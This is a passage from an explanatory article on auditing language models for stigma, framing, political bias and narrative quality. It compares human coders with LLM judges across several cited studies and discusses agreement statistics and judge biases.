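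Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the eight audited models. It received 18 stigma tags on the daily troubles vignettes, compared with 40 to 58 for the other three models in the main comparison. Favouritism alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because Claude would have had to miss more than half of the stigma in its own reasoning. A smaller bias is possible, and accuracy figures pooled across all the models cannot rule it out. The team tried Gemini 3 Pro as a judge on 30 examples, where its F1 was 88.5%. Having it score the full collection would have checked the ranking directly.

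BetterHelp funded the study and employs everyone who wrote it. The company sells online therapy, so it has a commercial interest in how chatbots compare with therapists. The team released its data and code, so others can relabel the reasoning with independent coders and a judge from outside the comparison.

### Where coders draw the line

Baes and colleagues studied text written by people, not models, but they provide the most detailed evidence on how hard it is to label stigma in free text. Of their 470 news and Reddit texts, 87 (18.5%) were labelled stigmatising after adjudication. This share does not estimate how common stigma is online, because random sampling produced few stigmatising texts and the team added texts that a model had flagged. In the last round, they also added texts on which Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 had disagreed. Those three models were later among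 the judges tested, so their error rates are probably higher than they would be on a random sample.

The specialist coders' agreement on whether a text was stigmatising was only 0.40 (AC1) across all rounds. In the second round, three experienced coders reached 0.62. In the third, a doctoral student replaced one of the professors and agreement fell to 0.22, even though the team had just introduced explicit decision rules. The student marked 67% of the texts as stigmatising, while the other two coders marked 30% and 25%. The written rules evidently did not convey the threshold the returning coders had learned to apply.

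The judges had similar trouble with the threshold:

| Judge and prompt | Share flagged | False positives | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, minimal prompt | 56.8% | 192 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5, definition, examples and rules | 42.6% | 135 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, definition only | 31.7% | 102 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, definition, examples and rules | 16.6% | 47 | 56 |

With the rules, Claude flagged a share of texts within two percentage points of the coders' 18.5%, but it found only 31 of the 87 stigmatising texts. The totals were close because its 47 false positives nearly offset the 56 cases it missed. An auditor who saw only the totals would think Claude's rate needed no correction. With the same error rates, Claude would flag about 13% of texts in a collection where 5% were stigmatising, and 24% where half were. Its accuracy of 78.1% was the highest in the main comparison, but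 a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 81.5%.

Some of these errors may come from the prompt. The rules given to the judges left out the coders' clause about using a condition's name as a metaphor and their exemption for criticism of a specific situation. In other cases, the models misinterpreted the text. They flagged a question about whether cannabis can lead to schizophrenia, which is negative but does not demean anyone. They often failed to flag a hopeful post by someone in recovery who had stayed away from a gathering out of shame about alcoholism.

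That post also shows why an auditor cannot adopt these rules unchanged. The coding scheme includes stigma that people experience or direct at themselves, and 15 of the 87 texts contained only stigma from the perspective of the person affected. If a user writes that her family calls her drinking an excuse, and the model sympathetically repeats this, the answer could count as stigmatising. A model audit should separately record whether the answer itself endorses the view. The scheme has a category for condescension, but only eight texts fell into it and only two into personal blame, too few to show whether a judge can detect either.

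The coders' labels also had no statistically significant association with existing classifiers' output for general sentiment (*p* = 0.28), sentiment towards the condition (*p* = 0.31) or hate speech (*p* = 0.81). Toxicity scores correlated with stigma at only 0.06 (95% interval about −0.03 to 0.15, *n* = 470), which is consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one. Deliberately searching for difficult texts may have weakened the associations.

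### Stigma in conversation

In the studies above, models answered survey questions or prompts about a condition. *SDARE-Bench* tests how models respond when stigma is already present in the conversation. It has 1,138 messages from single users and 1,388 group chats, in which four speakers exchange eight turns and then ask for advice or help with wording. Language models wrote these items to cover 93 stigmatised characteristics, and the researchers removed any that one of five harmful content detectors flagged. Some items contain no stigma and serve as controls.

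Eight models, none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, expressed stigma in 31% of replies to single users and 69% of replies to groups. When a single user expressed stigma, 69% of replies did too, compared with 13% when the user was its target. In group chats that contained stigma, the rate was 80%, rising to 97.5% when the researchers replaced the target and the person defending them with two more people who agreed with the stigma. Only 14 replies to the controls were stigmatising across all eight models. The overall rates therefore depend on how many items of each kind the researchers wrote, and they mostly measure whether models go along with a view someone else introduced.

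A small classifier scored the replies after being trained on 1,392 that four experts had labelled. Its F1 for the presence of stigma was 0.91. Because its input includes the conversation as well as the reply, it might have learned to flag any reply to a hostile group. To check this, the researchers replaced the replies in 100 such conversations with harmless ones, and the share flagged fell from 98% to 0%. This is a good test of whether the classifier's scores depend on the reply, but it doesn't cover the harder case of a reply that repeats the group's view in order to challenge it.

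Before reusing a trained classifier, an auditor should test it on the answers she is auditing. Baes and colleagues trained a model on interviews in which people talked to a chatbot about a character with depression. It was 92% accurate on other interviews from the same collection but 31% accurate on the researchers' news and Reddit texts, about three-quarters of which it flagged.

*SDARE-Bench* also reports that the same eight models expressed stigma just 2.4% of the time on an older test, SocialStigmaQA, which allows only "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The researchers suggest that fixed answers may hide stigma. But Moore's questions also had fixed answers, and even GPT-4o gave stigmatising ones 38% of the time. The two tests ask about different situations and used different models, so the contrast with free text may come as much from the questions as from the format. To test the effect of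 format alone, an auditor could give one model the same user messages twice, first asking whether it agrees with the user and then letting it reply freely.

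## Auditing framing

An answer can be accurate and respectful and still steer readers through its framing. In the most widely used definition, Robert Entman (1993) describes framing as selecting and emphasizing some aspects of a subject in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or how to remedy it.

Suppose two models answer the question "Why are so many people homeless in my city?" One writes:

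> Homelessness is usually more common where rents are high compared with incomes. When cheap flats are scarce, a lost job or a rent rise can leave someone homeless. Rent subsidies and new low-cost housing help people keep a home.

The other writes:

> Many people who sleep on the street have a mental illness or an addiction. Either can make it hard to keep a job or a tenancy, and life outdoors makes both conditions worse. Outreach and treatment help people recover.

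Both answers are accurate, but coders looking for Entman's four elements would record different things:

| Element | Housing answer | Health answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People cannot afford a home | Ill people are living on the street |
| Cause | High rents and too few cheap flats | Mental illness and addiction |
| Moral judgement | None stated | None stated |
| Remedy | Subsidies and new housing | Outreach and treatment |

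A reader may still infer a moral judgement, for example that the city has failed its poorer residents. The codebook has to specify whether coders should record such inferences.

The two answers share a topic and a calm tone, and neither takes a stance on a disputed proposal, such as a ban on sleeping in parks. Someone who accepts the health frame could oppose the ban because arrests harm sick people, or support it because it might bring them into treatment. An audit of stance, such as IssueBench, would therefore miss the difference between the answers.

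These answers differ in emphasis because each includes different facts. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) contrasts emphasis framing with equivalency framing, which states the same fact in two logically equivalent ways, such as "quitting smoking lengthens your life" and "smoking shortens your life". An audit of free-text answers mostly has to deal with emphasis, since two models seldom select exactly the same facts.

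Frames can also be generic or issue-specific. *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (Arora, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the communication researcher Claes de Vreese. Generic frames, such as economics, morality or crime, apply to many subjects and allow comparisons between them. An issue-specific frame, such as "a shortage of cheap housing", captures more detail but applies to only one subject.

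Generic frames can put opposite messages in the same category. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, found that news articles with an economic frame could defend fossil fuels as necessary for growth or warn of the economic damage from climate change. Likewise, a generic economic code would group the housing answer with a complaint about what homeless people cost taxpayers.

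### Coding the elements separately

A coder who has to name a whole frame makes several judgements at once. In 2008 the communication researchers Jörg Matthes and Matthias Kohring proposed separating them:

1. Coders answer a narrow question about each element, such as whether the text names high rents as a cause or recommends treatment.
2. Software groups texts with similar patterns of answers, a procedure called cluster analysis.
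3. The researcher examines each group and interprets its typical combination of elements as a frame.

If many answers blame high rents and recommend subsidies, that combination emerges as a frame even if nobody expected it. The method should raise reliability because each question leaves less room for interpretation. Coders also do not need to know which frame their codes will form. This reduces the risk of what Kunjar and colleagues, following Matthes and Kohring, call "coder frames", which reflect the coder's first impressions more than the text.

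The method can lose information about prominence, which is central to Entman's definition. A yes-or-no code gives a cause in the opening sentence the same weight as one in a closing aside. The method can also miss a frame expressed through metaphor. For example, an answer that describes "a tide of tents" suggests a threat without naming a cause or a remedy. The researcher must also choose how many groups to keep, and a rare frame may go unnoticed within a larger group.

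Coders can agree often on each element and much less often on the combination. If two coders agree on each of four elements 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across elements, they will agree on all four about 66% of the time.

Otmakhova and Frermann tested a related approach on US news articles about climate change. Coders identified each story's hero, villain and victim, and which of the three it focused on. They also recorded whether the story promoted or resisted climate action, and what it implied about collective action and outside control. Alpha for these components ranged from 0.67 to 0.82. Each combination of components corresponded to one of 16 narrative frames, such as "12 years to save the world".

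On a sample of 30 articles, two coders who coded each component separately chose exactly the same combination 63% of the time. Another pair, who picked one of the 16 frames from short descriptions, agreed 37% of the time. The comparison favours separate coding, but the coders who worked by component were also both specialists in framing, and they received the hero, villain and victim already labelled. When other coders identified those characters themselves, they matched an expert on 85%, 86% and 93% of articles respectively. If disagreements are independent, having to identify the characters as well would reduce the 63% to about 43%, so much of the advantage may come from the supplied labels.

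### How well people agree on frames

Agreement between coders depends on the unit of coding. In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026) studied eight ways writers use time to persuade, such as urgency ("the next 48 hours are critical") and nostalgia. Two to four coders labelled the sentences of about 50 English and 50 German articles. The researchers then gave each article every label that a coder had used on any of its sentences.

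| Krippendorff's alpha | English sentences | English articles | German sentences | German articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any temporal frame | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average of the eight frames | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Coders usually agree more about articles than about sentences, because two coders may notice the same nostalgia in different sentences. But for temporal anchoring, which interprets the present through a past event, alpha in English fell from 0.59 for sentences to 0.43 for articles. One stray label can make coders disagree about a whole article. An auditor who reports the share of answers with a frame therefore needs to measure agreement on whole answers.

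Mahmoud and colleagues also excluded quoted and reported speech, since coders disagreed about whether the journalist or the speaker was doing the persuading. That rule would be risky in an audit of model output, because text that attributes every opinion to "critics" or "supporters" can still frame an issue through whose views it includes.

Kunjar and colleagues studied US news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers developed a codebook with seven issue-specific frames and labelled 100 articles. Their average kappa was 0.57 in the first round and rose to 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and coded again.

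The higher figure shows that the two coders could resolve many of their initial disagreements by discussing them. It does not show that other coders would produce the same labels from the codebook, which is why reliability studies report agreement before such discussions. It also does not show that the agreed labels were correct, because one coder may have deferred to the other. The coders could have separately coded a new batch of articles to test whether they had learned a common rule or only settled particular cases. Even the 0.57 may overstate how well outsiders would agree, since both coders had helped write the codebook.

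### Language models as frame coders

Kunjar and colleagues compared coding by people, by classifiers trained on labelled articles, and by language models given instructions. The models labelled whether each article was mainly about mpox and which frames it contained. The reference labels came from one coder's second round of coding. The table gives kappa for both tasks and for two individual frames, with the share of test articles containing each frame in parentheses.

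| Coder | Relevance | All frames | Sexual stigma and transmission (38%) | Racial disparities and the disease's name (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| People, second round | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Naïve Bayes (trained word counts) | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| DeBERTa (trained classifier) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
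| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

The trained classifiers did best at judging relevance, for which repeated use of the word "monkeypox" is a good clue. DeBERTa, trained to identify frames on 400 labelled articles, also beat every language model on the most common frame. Claude did better on most of the rarer frames, for which the classifiers had few examples. Results for individual rare frames are imprecise because only about 12 test articles discussed racial disparities or the disease's name.

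The paper concludes that manual coding was the most reliable method. That conclusion is based on the second round, after the human coders had talked to each other. Claude had no equivalent discussion, and its score of 0.63 is slightly higher than the coders' first-round agreement. The study is therefore good evidence that discussion helps, but weak evidence that a person working alone from the codebook would code more reliably than the model. Llama did not improve similarly when given human feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

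Mahmoud and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on temporal frames. It found 67% of the sentences that coders had marked as containing one, but only 34% of its flags were correct, so it flagged about twice as many sentences as the coders did. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on the team's labels, found 54% of the marked sentences, and 60% of its flags were correct. An auditor with a few hundred labelled texts should test a trained classifier alongside an LLM judge.

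A lenient measure can hide such errors. Arora and colleagues had Mistral-7B assign any of 15 generic frames to news articles. At least one of its labels matched the human coders' labels for 95.7% of the articles, but its F1 was only 0.50. If coders gave an article three labels, a model that picked four of the 15 frames at random would match at least one of them 64% of the time.

### The same record with the gender changed

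Audits of how models frame people or issues often compare paired texts instead of coding frames directly. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, created male and female versions of care records for 617 older people in London. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Both versions of a record describe the same needs, so a fair model should on average summarise them in the same way.

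Rickman compared the summaries using sentiment classifiers and word counts, both for individual words and for four themes, such as physical health. Before using the classifiers, Rickman ran them on the original paired records and rejected one that scored the male and female versions differently. The scores from the other two had a correlation of only 0.09, so they cannot both be good measures of the same thing. But both classifiers scored the summaries by Google's Gemma 7B as more negative for men than for women.

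The word counts help explain why:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing his condition. In one pair of summaries, the man was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was described as independent despite her limitations. The summaries define the problem differently, since he appears to need help while she appears to be coping. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in almost 1.6 million checks, so most of the differences came from what the summaries left out. A care manager who relied on these summaries might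 give the man higher priority.

Llama 3 8B showed no significant differences on any measure. It had also tidied the records and swapped the genders before the test, so it was the only model summarising text in its own wording. Rickman kept only pairs with matching sentence and word counts, so the swap itself is unlikely to have introduced a difference.

Word counts can show that Gemma used different language, but not what share of women's summaries understated their needs. To estimate that share, coders who do not know each person's gender would have to rate how serious the needs appear in a random sample of summaries. The Gemma and Llama models were both released in 2024, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current models.

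### Opposing requests about the same issue

Political prompts are harder to pair because each side asks for something different. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, made by combining 150 mostly American topics with nine types of task. In one pair, for example, the model might be asked to write an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'.

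The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read both answers and decided whether one was better or the two were similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical guide to the test, a pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. When the answers were arguments, the grader was told to consider their evidence and persuasiveness. The test separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

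| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. The test conditions were not fully equal, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

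To validate the grader, Anthropic had other models grade answers to 250 of the prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.55. These figures imply chance agreement of about 82%, which is what two graders would reach if each called one pair in ten uneven. In that case, when one grader called a pair uneven, the other would agree only about 60% of the time.

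The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was neutral but avoided the request, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how a grader interprets even-handedness. In a similar comparison, people agreed with one another 85% of the time, but Anthropic does not report how often people agreed with Claude.

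Paired prompts hold the topic and task constant, so a model that writes dull essays for everyone loses no points. They can still miss several kinds of framing:

- Both answers may share a frame. Essays for and against a ban on sleeping in parks could be equally persuasive and both treat homelessness as a problem of public order.
- The percentage does not show which side benefited. A model that favours the left in all of its uneven pairs gets the same score as one whose uneven pairs are split equally.
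- The evidence may not be balanced. If research strongly supports one position, a model cannot give both sides equally good evidence without overstating the weaker case.
- Opposing requests do not show how a model frames an issue when the user takes no side.

### One topic asked five ways

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes neutral questions. Its test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five questions per topic: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged, from liberal and conservative perspectives. GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

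- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the question
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without a good reason.

Selective coverage is the closest of these to framing, while dismissing or amplifying the user's view has more to do with how the model treats the user. In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025), the technology journalist Benj Edwards argues that the paper reveals something different from the objectivity OpenAI describes.

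OpenAI reports little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Charged liberal questions affected the answers most. However, the questions on each topic are less closely matched than Anthropic's pairs. In the set on family values, the neutral question asks whether young mothers are happy, while the charged liberal one concerns women's rights and bodily autonomy. A difference between their scores could come from the subject or the strength of the language instead of the political direction.

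OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most requests are not about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, for example, 0.01% of the total would equal 1% of the political ones. The low figure suggests that the grader rarely flags unbiased answers, but it does not show how many biased ones the grader misses.

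OpenAI used its own reference answers to refine the grader's instructions and check the grader's scores. Even these answers did not score zero. OpenAI gives no figure for agreement between the grader and human coders.

### Companies as their own judges

Both companies used one of their own models to grade their own products. Judges may prefer their own output, so Claude could have favoured Claude over its rivals in Anthropic's test. The results give little sign of this, since Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher and using GPT-5 as the grader produced broadly similar results. OpenAI tested only its own models, so GPT-5 thinking could have favoured the GPT-5 models over older ones, which would exaggerate the reported improvement.

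A company would still influence the standard even if a different grader applied it. Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing views even-handedly, then tests whether it does. OpenAI built its evaluation to test and train its models. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. Another auditor could therefore reasonably choose a different standard and get a different ranking.

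In a 2026 update before the US midterm elections, Anthropic again said it aims to give different viewpoints equal depth, engagement and rigour. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues (2026) tested how loaded terms in a question affect the stance of the answer, but they did not measure its frame.

Human readers can notice a slant that paired tests do not detect. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how language models discussed contentious topics. A model with such a slant can still score high on even-handedness, because it can argue well for either side on request and still frame its ordinary answers in one side's terms. An auditor could test for this by adding a neutral question to each of Anthropic's prompt pairs and having coders from both parties record the problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy in all three answers.

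## Auditing narrative quality

A coder can record how a text frames homelessness without judging the text's quality, but people who audit stories usually want that judgment. This is difficult because a good story has several properties that vary separately. Its events should make sense together (coherence) and happen because of one another (causal structure). Its characters need believable motives, its turns should be hard to foresee, and its sentences should read well. A model can do well on one property and badly on another, for example by writing polished prose about characters who act for no reason.

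Narrative quality also depends on the reader, since a twist surprises only someone who did not expect it. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) scores stories on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Empathy measures how well the reader understood the characters' emotions, and engagement measures how well the story held the reader's attention.

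*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) advises researchers to measure individual attributes instead of seeking a single benchmark of "narrative quality". A total score can penalise a story for achieving its purpose. For example, *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) notes that a soothing bedtime story is not suspenseful, and suspense would make it worse.

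Raters can interpret a story differently even when they are judging a narrow property, such as whether it is logical. In one test story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks around the shop for something else he can afford. One rater called this illogical. Another assumed that Evan had left the bicycle money at home but still had some cash with him.

### Scales, checklists and choices

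| Format | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | How surprising was the ending, from 1 to 5? | Every story gets a score that the auditor can average | Raters differ in strictness, and good stories pile up at the top |
| Checklist | Does the ending feel earned, yes or no? | It shows where a story fails | A brilliant ending counts no more than an adequate one |
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two stories is better? | It can separate two stories that would both get a 5 | The better story may still be bad |

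The Torrance Test of Creative Writing is a checklist of 14 yes-or-no tests covering areas such as pacing, the ending and character development. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues designed it with eight writing experts for *Art or Artifice?* (2023). Ten other experts then applied it to 12 *New Yorker* stories and 36 stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, with three experts assessing each story. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, averaged 0.41 on individual tests. The experts' total scores correlated at 0.69, though the large differences in quality between the stories probably raised that figure. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%.

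When used as judges, the same three models agreed with the experts' majority verdict about as often as expected by chance, with average kappas from −0.01 to 0.04. GPT-4 did best on originality of thought, with a kappa of 0.31.

Both the writing and the judging have since improved. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) cites two 2026 studies as evidence that readers often find the best models' stories more pleasing than human ones. That depends on which human writers the models are compared with and on who is reading. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), 18 trained annotators compared 100 pairs of stories and judged the human one more creative in 88.

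*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 2,480 pairs of human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories to a shared prompt. The "better" story in each pair was the one with clearly more upvotes. *LitBench* balanced the pairs for length and used only those in which the more popular story was posted later, so that extra time online could not explain its lead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more popular story 73% of the time, small open models 56–60%, and models trained on other Reddit pairs 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. These judges can evidently predict what Reddit users like, which may not be what an editor or a novelist would choose.

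### A judge that gave almost everything a five

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 human stories from the same forum and 20 stories from each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3. 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them. They gave 441 ratings, or about 2.2 per story. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was the judge and scored each dimension in a separate request.

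| Average score | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Readers rated the AI stories significantly higher on elaboration and authenticity, and their ratings did not differ significantly on the other nine dimensions. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 and gave every one a perfect score on six: effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity. The judge was a Llama model and none of the AI stories came from one, so this was not strictly a preference for its own output.

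Tutone and colleagues could therefore properly compare the judge with readers only on the human stories. Kendall's rank correlation between the two was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Several details of the design make these results harder to interpret. For readers, a 5 meant "excellent", but the judge's instructions defined it as clear, unambiguous evidence of the quality, a standard that a competent but ordinary story could easily meet. The judge also never saw the writing prompts, although two dimensions, effectiveness and usefulness, partly concern how well a story answers its prompt. Of the volunteers, 91% were native Italian speakers, and the study offered the human stories in an Italian translation by Gemini 3 Pro. Readers who chose the translation rated an amateur's plot in a model's prose, which may have hidden differences in style. The study doesn't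 report how well readers agreed with one another, so there is no human figure to compare with the judge's.

It also tested seven formulas that researchers use in place of raters. One, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text's wording does not appear on the web. The index's correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07.

### A judge that did as well as one more annotator

Liu, Muston and colleagues set a much narrower task. A writer receives a five-sentence story with its second sentence changed and has to rewrite the ending to fit. The team collected 200 retellings, 50 by people and 150 by three small models. Three co-authors, who didn't know the source of each retelling, rated whether it was logical, whether its events connected ("rational") and whether it kept the main stages of the original ("complete"). A fourth score, narrativity, is the number of stages present from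 a plot scheme by the theorist Tzvetan Todorov, such as a disruption and an attempt to repair it.

| Spearman correlation | One annotator with the median of the other two | Gemini 3 Flash with the median of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Rational | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Complete | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Narrativity | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Gemini's average is slightly higher than the annotators', but three people make a steadier standard than two. If two single raters correlate at *r*, one rater's correlation with the average of *k* others is

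√*k* × *r*/√(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one annotator's ratings correlate at 0.40 with the combined ratings of two others, the correlation (*r*) between two individual annotators is about 0.33. The same annotator would then correlate at 0.44 with three others combined. If we treat medians like averages, Gemini did as well as a fourth annotator would have.

### Ceilings and narrow ranges

A correlation depends on the stories as well as the judge. Suppose readers and two judges score eight stories on a scale from 1 to 8. The second judge scores every story two points higher than the first does, up to the maximum of 8.

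| Story | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Strict judge | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Generous judge | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Across all eight stories, the strict judge's rank correlation with readers is 0.90. On the best four alone it falls to 0.60, although the judge makes the same kind of mistake throughout. This is restriction of range, in which small errors can change the order of stories that are close in quality. The generous judge's correlation is 0.88 on all eight stories but falls further, to 0.26, on the best four because three of them received the top score, which is a ceiling effect. If all four had scored 8, the correlation would be undefined, as it was for the AI stories on six of Tutone's dimensions.

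The human stories' scores also showed a ceiling effect. The stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so at most about one in ten can have scored a full point below the maximum.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap arises because Kendall's correlation is usually smaller than Spearman's on the same data. For normally distributed scores without ties, a Kendall value of 0.31 corresponds to a Spearman value of about 0.45, and 0.23 to about 0.34. The conversion is rough here because ratings on a five-point scale have many ties, but Llama may have done about as well on elaboration as Gemini did on average, though Llama still did no better than chance on surprise.

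The choice of judge matters too. Liu, Muston and colleagues ran two smaller open models on the same retellings, and neither averaged more than 0.30. Gemini, like the annotators, rated the human retellings highest on every criterion, while the smaller judges did so only for narrativity. Not every judge, therefore, prefers machine-written stories. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, released in 2024, and say they could not examine whether others share its bias.

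The retellings also differed more in quality. The team picked the 50 prompts where the three models' answers differed most, and the models were small enough to make obvious mistakes, such as describing the same plane crash twice. Forum stories and stories by leading models are harder to tell apart.

Noise in the readers' scores also lowers the correlation. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with readers is at most √*R*, where *R* is the reliability of the readers' average score. In the collection that Chhun and colleagues used, the average of three readers had a reliability of only 0.28 for surprise, which implies about 0.21 for two readers and a limit near 0.45. If Tutone's readers were similar, a modest correlation for surprise was inevitable, but not one as low as 0.01.

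The remaining factor, the dimension itself, has the strongest evidence because two studies varied it while keeping the judge and the stories the same. The ceiling cannot explain the difference between Tutone's elaboration and surprise scores, since the judge's scores varied more for surprise. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a judge and human reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts. They agreed on which text followed its instructions better in 63% of pairs (weighted kappa 0.54) and on which was better written in 40% (kappa 0.08). Each pair had only one reviewer, so some of the disagreement may be personal taste.

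Model judges also do well when a task depends little on taste. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had models fill in missing sentences in stories and news articles. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, scored 300 of the results for qualities such as coherence and fluency. Its scores correlated with those of two human raters at 0.60 and 0.56.

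Surprise may be especially hard to score because it happens during reading, and Tutone's judge had the whole story before it gave a score. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, instead gave GPT-5.4-mini a story up to a certain point and asked it to rate how suspenseful or funny the latest part was, from 0 to 100. Its scores broadly followed the average of ten readers' scores, though differences of less than 10 points meant little. An auditor could measure surprise similarly by stopping the story before its twist and asking both readers and the judge what will happen next.

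### Ranking writers and scoring single stories

Most audits compare models, which does not require a judge to be right about every story. Chhun and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings of 1,056 stories, most of them written by language models that predate ChatGPT. For single stories, the best judge's Kendall correlation with the human ratings was 0.25. When the researchers averaged the scores for each source of stories and ranked the sources, the correlation rose to 0.70, close to the 0.73 that individual human raters reached.

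Averaging has this effect because random errors cancel. Suppose one model's stories are half a point better than another's, and the judge's error on each story has a standard deviation of one point. For two stories exactly half a point apart, the judge scores the better one higher 64% of the time. Averaged over 100 such stories from each model, its scores rank the models correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

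A judge's bias towards one writer's style does not average out. Tutone's judge would rank all five models above the human authors for creativity, although readers saw no clear difference. It could not rank the models against one another because they all averaged 5.00.

The 0.70 also comes from sources that were easy to separate. The same judge's average scores out of 5 were 1.5 for one of the older story generators, 2.6 for GPT-2 and 3.4 for the human authors. Today's leading models are much closer together. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people and GPT-4o agreed on which method of generating stories was best overall, but there were so few methods to rank that they could have agreed by chance. An auditor ranking current models should check the judge's ranking against human ratings of those models, and use pairwise choices if the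 scores cluster near the top of the scale.

### Sameness across stories

Rating stories one at a time cannot show whether a model keeps writing nearly the same story, because the rater does not see the others. Suppose one model writes a hundred stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper called Elias, and another writes a hundred different stories. If every story deserves a 4, both models average 4, and more accurate scoring would not reveal the difference.

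In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four models using five prompts. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

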